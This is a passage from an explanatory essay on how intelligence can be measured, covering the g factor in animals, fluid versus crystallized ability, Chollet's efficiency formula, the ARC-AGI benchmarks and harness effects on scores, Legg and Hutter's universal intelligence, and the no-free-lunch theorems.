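Other animals also show something like a general factor, but a weaker one. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that the main factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. By the formula above, that share corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23 between tasks. The main factor would account for 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. In 2020, Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive measures in animals and found an average of about 0.19, well below the human figure. They considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

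Even a strong *g* in mice would not put mice and people on one scale. A mouse's score measures how far it is from the average mouse, relative to how much mice vary, on tasks that suit mice, so it can't be converted to a human IQ. Giving two species the same tests would not be enough either. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries pine seeds for the winter, can find thousands of hiding places months later. Suppose nutcrackers and monkeys both took a test of memory for places and a test of learning from companions, and the two tests correlated within each species. Each species would have a general factor, but the average nutcracker might still score higher on the memory test and the average monkey on the learning test, and neither factor would determine how to weigh the two tests against each other.

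A scale across species needs data on differences between species. In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland compiled such data for 62 primate species by counting published reports of tool use, innovation, learning from others and similar behaviour, and adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. One component accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. This supports a rough ranking of primates, at least in the kinds of behaviour that field workers notice and report. To place mice or AI systems on the same scale, researchers would need comparable measures for them and would have to show that these measures still rise and fall together with them included.

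## The difference between intelligence and knowledge

In the early 1940s Raymond Cattell proposed that *g* was two abilities. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from prior knowledge, and crystallized knowledge is what a person has learned and practised. CHC theory still lists them separately. A total score mixes them, so it can't show whether someone worked out an answer or already knew it. This uncertainty is especially serious when testing AI systems, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

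Psychologists test fluid reasoning with puzzles that should be equally unfamiliar to everyone. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing, works out how the shapes change along the rows and columns, and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Tests of crystallized knowledge ask for facts or the meanings of words. A person who has never seen or heard the word "lugubrious" can't work out its meaning by reasoning alone.

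Reasoning and knowledge change differently with age. In studies that test people of all ages at the same time, scores on matrix puzzles peak in early adulthood and then fall, while vocabulary scores keep rising until people are in their fifties or sixties. Some of the fall comes from comparing generations, because the older people in such a study usually had less schooling. Studies that follow the same people for decades find that reasoning declines later, often from about sixty, but vocabulary still holds up better. Testers score IQ within age groups, so a 70-year-old with an IQ of 100 on a matrix test typically solves fewer puzzles than a 25-year-old with the same IQ.

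Within an age group, people who are good at matrix puzzles also tend to know more words. Cattell explained this with his investment theory, in which people invest their fluid ability in learning. How much they learn depends on how well they reason and on their schooling, interests and effort. The retest study in the previous section suggests that vocabulary also influences reasoning.

Investment theory also implies that two people can have the same vocabulary, and so get the same score on a vocabulary test, even if one learned quickly from a few books and the other learned slowly from many.

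### Intelligence as a rate of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet separated intelligence from knowledge by defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from its training. He treated skill as the product of this process, so a trained chess network is not intelligent in his sense, however well it plays, though the procedure that trained it may be.

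Chollet used algorithmic complexity to measure knowledge and experience in the same units. The complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a program that outputs a million random digits usually has to be about as long as the digits themselves. H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when given *t* as input, so it measures how much of the information in *s* is missing from *t*.

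Let Sol be the shortest program that solves a task well enough. Chollet's formula then has four main parts:

- Skill, θ, is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. A weight, ω, expresses how much we value reaching it.
- Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of Sol that the system cannot get from its starting state or from the simplest program that fits the training examples. It equals H(Sol | TrainSol, Start) / H(Sol).
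- Priors, P, are the share of Sol already present at the start, or [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] / H(Sol).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information available to the system at each step of training, added up over all the steps and divided by H(Sol).

The intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where C is a course of training that leads to the required skill and *p*(C) is its probability. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore gets half the credit.

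A task has high generalization difficulty when the simplest summary of past examples isn't enough for new ones. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", which fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

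Suppose Ana and Ben learn a new card game and end up playing equally well. Both start with 30 per cent of the solution, because they know other card games, and GD is 0.5 for both. Ana needs 10 practice games and Ben needs 100. Each game offers them new information worth 2 per cent of the solution. Ben misses much of it, so it is still new to him in the next game and counts again. His total can therefore exceed 100 per cent of the solution. A third player is a program whose designers built in 95 per cent of the solution. If we set ω and θ to 1 and assume that training always works, the scores are as follows.

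| Player | GD | Priors | Experience | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| Program | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

Ben practised ten times as much as Ana, but her score is only 4.6 times his because the score also counts their priors, which are the same. The program plays as well as they do but gets almost no credit for it.

The result is a single number, but it depends on which tasks we include and on the weights ω. Chollet accepts this and recommends choosing tasks that matter to humans, which brings back the weighting problem from the first section. No one can calculate the number exactly, either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test should control for than as a way to calculate a score. Chollet does not claim that it is the only correct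 definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet's formula also leaves out how long a system thinks and how much energy it uses, which he lists as other kinds of efficiency one could add.

### A lookup machine, an old doctor and a man without new memories

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without any reasoning. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought that such a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. The machine also counts as unintelligent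 under Chollet's formula, because its priors contain the whole solution and its generalization difficulty is zero.

Nobody could build the machine in Block's example, which takes its replies from stored conversations. If a conversation had 100 remarks, with only ten sensible choices for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that does well in long, unpredictable conversations must therefore produce at least some of its replies in another way. Good answers can still be strong evidence of intelligence, even though Block's example shows that the two are not the same.

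A sixty-year-old doctor may have become slow at unfamiliar puzzles but have seen thousands of rashes, while a brilliant first-year student has seen none. A patient with a rash should go to the doctor, but if both had to learn a new kind of scanner, the student would probably be ahead within a month. Chollet's definition makes the student more intelligent, which fits one common use of the word. But neither is better at everything, and the patient needs to know about the doctor's experience. The kind of slowness also matters, because someone who takes an hour over every decision but can learn from a single example would score highly on Chollet's formula.

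After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test. He could reason about a problem but could not build on that work the next day. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) objects that Chollet defines intelligence by learning, which is only one of many parts of human intelligence, and Molaison's case supports this objection. Chollet could reply that working out an unfamiliar puzzle is a kind of learning, completed in minutes, but then whether Molaison was intelligent by this definition would depend on how long the test lasted.

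### Artificial achievement

Novelty is central to how Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a machine that uses computation. A proper test must be standardized, have answers that experts agree on, and be new to whoever takes it. Ideally, test-takers should not even know what kind of question to expect.

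Schools make a similar distinction. An end-of-year examination measures achievement, meaning how well pupils have mastered what they were taught. An intelligence test becomes a test of achievement too if a pupil has practised every question on it. Gignac and Szodorai argue that much the same happens when developers train a system on a kind of task and then test it on that kind of task. They call the result "artificial achievement", or in some cases artificial expertise, and in 2024 they saw far less evidence of artificial intelligence than of either. They accept that machines could have general intelligence, which they identify with the shared variance in the performance of artificial systems. Ilić and Gignac looked for such a common factor in language models' scores.

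The proposal usefully makes people ask what a system has practised. But novelty comes in degrees. Almost every pupil would find the sum 48,317 × 6,092 new but the method for solving it familiar, and Gignac and Szodorai's definition doesn't specify how different a task must be to count as new. The definition also fits poorly with the tests psychologists use. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question, which people can answer only if they have met the word before. Vocabulary tests are among the best single measures of *g* in people, so a strict novelty rule would remove some of the most informative parts of an IQ test.

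Training does not rule out intelligence. People spend years at school practising how to reason, and nobody thinks this makes their reasoning fake. It is more useful to ask how far a trained ability extends beyond the practised material, which we can find out only by testing it on tasks that are less and less like that material.

### The case for knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, pioneers of AI programs that encoded human expertise, argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a system performs at a high level mainly because of what it knows about its field, including facts, methods and rules of thumb. They called this the knowledge principle. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had seen evidence for it in MYCIN, a program developed there in the 1970s that chose antibiotics by applying several hundred simple rules taken from specialists. Eight experts judged MYCIN's prescriptions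 for ten meningitis cases and found 65 per cent acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best of the Stanford faculty members.

MYCIN contained no knowledge outside infectious disease. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a system could handle surprises by falling back on general knowledge and on analogies with distant fields, which would require a very large store of common sense. Lenat spent almost four decades building one by hand, called Cyc. It grew to millions of assertions but never became the self-educating system he had hoped for. This suggests that a great deal of knowledge is not enough, though it doesn't refute the knowledge principle, because Lenat may have chosen a bad way to acquire the knowledge.

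In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. The master's advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random, so his memory was no better in general. He did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces and so had fewer things to remember. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these groups. They tested only three people, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the large effect on real positions has held up well.

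Someone who tested a chess master's memory only with positions from real games would conclude that he had an extraordinary mind. Random boards come closer to testing fluid reasoning because his knowledge hardly helps there. Fluid reasoning does contribute to chess skill, but a 2016 review found a correlation of only about 0.24.

Knowledge affects reasoning too. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must say which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only about one in ten choose A and 7, the correct answer. Most people get it right when the same logic is put in a more familiar form, where the rule is that beer drinkers must be above a certain age and the cards show drinks and ages. These results suggest that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded,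 goes too far when it claims that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain while human reasoning does not.

### Can a test do without knowledge?

Cattell tried to build a "culture-free" intelligence test out of abstract shapes, and later renamed it, more modestly, "culture fair". Matrix puzzles are meant to do the same, but in 1987 James Flynn reported that Dutch conscripts in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher on a matrix test than those in 1952. Genes cannot change that fast. More schooling and more experience with abstract symbols are likelier explanations, so even a test without words probably draws on something people have learned.

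Chollet proposes that an intelligence test rely only on knowledge that all test-takers share. Developmental psychologists have argued that humans are born with some basic expectations, called core knowledge, and he lists four kinds: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that space has a basic geometry. A fair test for people and machines would require only these. He admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list. Adults also have decades of practice using these expectations, while a machine has them only if its designers or its training data supply them.

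### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, Chollet turned this proposal into the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which is still the main attempt to measure fluid reasoning in machines. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, such as filling in every enclosed space. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the organisers keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private tasks, and that each task was solved by at least one of them.

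ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but combines several rules in one task. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 for the first version. At least two untrained people solved each task.

Both versions give the test-taker all the information at once, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that they measured "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, or environments, without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has a few controls, and must discover by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

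The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so there is no limit on how long a system can think between them. The score is a rough version of the experience term in Chollet's formula, and it does not account for priors.

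The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each environment finished it, which was the minimum for it to qualify. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A system that scores 100 per cent is therefore well above the average tester.

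The human standard has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the foundation first used the second-best of the ten players. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, which uses a more typical successful player, Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50 per cent and Gemini second with 0.40. These differences are too small to show which model was better, but all the models were clearly far below people.

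| Version | Early score | Intermediate scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 53.5% (contest, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 37.6% (Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Opus 4.6) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.2% (Claude Opus 5), both July 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026) |

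The contest entries ran on much smaller budgets than the commercial models. ARC Prize put the 2025 winner's cost at $0.20 per task and Opus 4.5's at $2.20.

Language models scored poorly on the first version for five years, even as they grew enormously. Scores jumped when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. Progress has since been so fast that assessments go out of date within months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that leading models scored close to humans on the first version but much lower on the second and third. By July, Opus 5 had passed 90 per cent on the second. On the third, the blogger Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, scored 7.8 per cent.

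Systems other than large language models also make progress on these tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. Case and Danger call this non-trivial fluid intelligence. But they gave the program ready-made detectors for the kinds of pattern that core knowledge covers, so part of its success would count as priors under Chollet's formula.

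### One model with two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two record scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

A reasoning model writes long private reasoning before it replies. Under the Standard harness, Astra loses this reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products to keep the reasoning between moves and condense it when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning levels.

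| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different settings, but the gap at the maximum setting is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points, and cost about $18,800 instead of $26,100. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

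OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had also cut off the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early moves as well as the reasoning behind them, a little like Molaison with a notebook. We would not normally test a person's reasoning that way, and the loss may lower scores more for models trained to rely on their earlier working than for models trained without it. Using the same interface for every provider therefore does not necessarily make the test equal.

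Some harnesses supply human strategy as well as preserving memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, built with as much human strategy as possible, that scored 95.3 per cent on the public games. In the foundation's trials, a harness that researchers designed around a few known games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one environment but left it at 0 on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to all users as fair but rejects anything made for the benchmark.

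The Provider Adapter passes that test, so Astra's 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score for the system that customers can use. The 62.7 per cent measures how well the model performs when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions too, and now reports both scores. Both depend on the kind of memory used as well as the model, so anyone ranking models by fluid reasoning has to state which kind each one had.

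### Fluid reasoning or targeted training

With the Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This would mean that Astra learns faster than people if experience within the game were the only input, but training is also an input. Astra may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, which would raise its priors and lower the generalization difficulty, and the score would not reflect either change. The 99.9 per cent run also cost about $342 per environment, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

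The foundation believes that developers have already trained, deliberately or not, on material like the first two versions. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a task given only as numbers. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. Developers can repeatedly have a model invent similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't prevent this if the invented tasks are similar enough to them.

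The ARC Prize Foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The clearest evidence about the effect of training comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited the model's ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2 per cent to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and only tied with two rivals. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on that genre of puzzle.

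Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that there were broader gains, but said they were far smaller. Opus 5's gains look like a mixture of general improvement and practice on the genre, in unknown proportions. In a statement on the launch page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt has since called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns new environments. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that ARC Prize's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

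Part of the difficulty may be visual. People see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive them as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends more on perception than on planning. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve at least one environment in the same text format once it had the right strategy. If perception does matter, some of the rise in scores could come from models getting better at reading grids.

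The scores therefore cannot distinguish fluid reasoning from targeted training. They do rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, because Astra had never seen the private games and had to work out the rules of each one by playing it. How far that ability extends beyond this style of game is unknown. A developer could find out by training two versions of a model, one with puzzle games and one without, and comparing them on both ARC-AGI-3 and a very different test. Outsiders can only keep inventing formats and testing models that were finished before each format appeared. The launch tests of ARC-AGI-3 came close to meeting that condition, although an early version had been public since the summer of 2025. All the launch scores were below 1 per cent, but the harness limited at least some of the models.

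## Definitions that average performance over all environments

Anyone who dislikes a system's score on ARC-AGI-3 can object to the choice of games. One way to avoid that objection is to include every environment. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and takes the range to be every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its measure averages an agent's performance over all of them to give a single number, which in principle could be calculated for a mouse, a person or a chess computer. This is the strongest theoretical case for measuring intelligence on a single scale, because nobody picks the tests by hand.

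### The formula and its terms

At each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, guessing "one" every time wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually learns this and changes its guess. The agent isn't told the goal and has to learn it from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. Because the rewards come from the environment, the goal is part of the environment, so chess played to win and chess played to lose are different environments.

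The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Each environment limits its rewards so that the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Chollet's formula uses the same kind of complexity.
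- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves it. This is also the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

The environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would add up to infinity. The weights in Υ add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

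Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. Examiners mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments are weighted most heavily.

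The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment could have a very intricate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but easy.

The measure penalises narrowness. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

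How an agent produces its actions doesn't affect its score. Block's lookup machine gets no credit under Chollet's definition, but a big enough table of good actions would have high universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter accept this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to build such a table. It stores what AIXI would do for the first *k* steps, after which the agent acts arbitrarily. If later rewards count for less and less, a large enough *k* brings the agent's score as close to AIXI's as desired.

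*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the grounds for the weights. One good reason to doubt those grounds is that Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, whereas the weights determine how much success in each environment counts. Specifying a hospital ward takes a much longer program than specifying noughts and crosses. Even if the program were only 100 bits longer, about a dozen typed characters, performance on the ward would count for about 10³⁰ times less. A defender can reply that an agent able to master nearly all simple environments would probably cope with the ward too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how skills transfer, and the formula does not guarantee it.

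### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A reference machine is like a programming language. If a language has a built-in command for drawing mazes, the programs for maze environments are short, but the same programs may be pages long in another language.

A world might have only two environments, a maze and an auction. A maze specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the auction, and an auction specialist does the reverse.

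| Reference machine | K(maze) | K(auction) | Maze specialist's score | Auction specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.250 |

The maze specialist is eight times as intelligent as the auction specialist on the first machine and one-eighth as intelligent on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The invariance theorem is supposed to limit this kind of dependence. For any two universal machines, an object's complexity on one differs from its complexity on the other by at most a constant *c*, which is the same for all objects. This is because either machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator.

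In the table, *c* = 3 is enough. But because complexity appears in the exponent, a difference of 3 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 8. If one weight rises and the other falls, their ratio can change by a factor of 64, which is the change from 8:1 to 1:8. The theorem is very useful for long objects, because a 1,000-bit translator is tiny compared with a million-bit object. Universal intelligence, however, gives most of its weight to environments with very short programs, which can be shorter than the translator.

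Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

### How far the score can be distorted

Leike and Hutter proved that the distortion has almost no limit if any universal machine is allowed. In their easiest construction, AIXI's first action would be to go left, and the trap is an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that starts by going left but gives full reward forever to every other agent. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and shares the remaining 1 per cent among all the others as before. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

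Leike and Hutter could also lower AIXI's score without changing the measure. AIXI uses its own reference machine to weight the environments it might be in, and they chose one that gives it what they call a dogmatic prior, a strong initial belief that departing from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows the routine as long as it brings reasonably high reward, and never learns that the belief is false. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random. Its score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum even when the measure uses an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets very nearly the highest possible score under some choice of the measure's reference machine.

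Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so dominance can't provide a ranking that holds whatever the weights. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment gives both the same experience until their actions first differ, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but they are not easy to exclude. Requiring that an acceptable machine need only a short translator to run an ordinary machine's programs would not reliably exclude them, because 10 bits are enough for a dogmatic prior that AIXI abandons only when its expected reward falls below one-thousandth. A translator in the other direction has to include the routine, but "do nothing" is a short routine. Someone also has to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI's intelligence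 is relative to the reference machine, although AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### Attempts to remove the arbitrariness

One response is to look for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by counting a machine as simple if other simple machines could emulate it with short programs. He looked for probabilities over machines that would stay the same when this test was applied repeatedly, and proved that none exist.

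Another option is to admit fewer environments. The trap works because one wrong step ruins an agent permanently, but in some environments an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier proof covering a large class of these. It shows that AIXI-like agents eventually perform optimally, whatever initial beliefs their weights express, provided they look far enough ahead. This doesn't help to rank the maze specialist against the auction specialist, because neither ever learns the other's task.

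José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. He graded them by a form of complexity that, unlike K, includes a program's running time and can be calculated by a computer. Continuing "a, d, g, j" (answer: m) has complexity 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (answer: g) has complexity 12. He kept only questions whose simplest rule is much simpler than any alternative, so a small change in the machine used to define complexity doesn't change the right answer. Legg and Hutter count this as an advantage, but they object that the test requires people or machines only to predict and never to act.

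In later work, Hernández-Orallo grouped tasks by difficulty, roughly the length of the simplest adequate solution, and reported performance at each level. This prevents a large number of easy tasks from outweighing the hard ones. But an auction and a maze can be equally difficult, so someone still has to decide how much each counts within a level.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, sampled environments more directly, by generating random programs. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that random sampling rarely produces a complex environment. They add that an approximation by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe used 100,000 environments, most of them meaningless individually, so it is impossible to tell from a score what an agent is good at. They propose placing existing tests in a space according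 to complexity and dissimilarity, so that adding a near-copy of a test adds little to a system's score. This improves on a plain average, but they have tried it only on simple domains so far, and they too have to choose how to measure dissimilarity.

### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to threaten the whole project. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search for good values of an unknown function *f* by trying one input after another. Let the inputs and the possible values be finite in number. For any two algorithms *a* and *b* that never try the same input twice, any number *m* of trials, and any way of scoring the values found,

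Σ P(score | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(score | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore performs equally well on average. That includes one that climbs downhill when it is looking for a peak.

A version for learning is easy to check by hand. A learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and guesses the fourth. The sixteen possible strings form eight pairs that share their first three digits. In each pair, one string ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any rule for guessing is right about exactly one of them. Every rule therefore scores 8 out of 16, whether it continues the pattern in the first three digits or breaks it.

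If the no-free-lunch theorem described our world, general intelligence would be impossible, because an agent's gains on some problems would be cancelled by losses on others. But the theorem assumes that every function is equally likely, and Legg and Hutter replied that universal intelligence does not weight environments equally. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, reports that for a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set gives another function in the set. Few practical problems meet this condition. On a map of hills, for example, nearby points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce random spikes instead of hills.

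Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use compression to make the point. Fewer than one in 500,000 long strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so if every string is equally likely, the data will almost always have no pattern for anyone to learn. Real data, however, compress well. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, neural networks designed for photographs learned from them, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models preferred simple number sequences even before training. Data from very different fields seem to share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all data are equally likely absurd for real situations.

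Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not recommend a uniform distribution over problems. But he argues that showing real problems are not equally likely does not show which algorithm suits them, since performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems that actually occur. His example is a scientist who always picks the learning method with the worst record on held-out data. Over all possible problems, that scientist wins as often as a colleague who picks the best. Hardly anyone would copy the first scientist, but that preference rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to write down. He also rejects attempts to refute the theorems with Kolmogorov complexity, which in his view just assume a particular distribution.

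The theorem is therefore compatible with general intelligence in a structured world, where one agent can be better than another in nearly every environment they are likely to encounter. It also means that "better on average" is meaningless until someone specifies which environments are likely or important.

### The case against any single weighting

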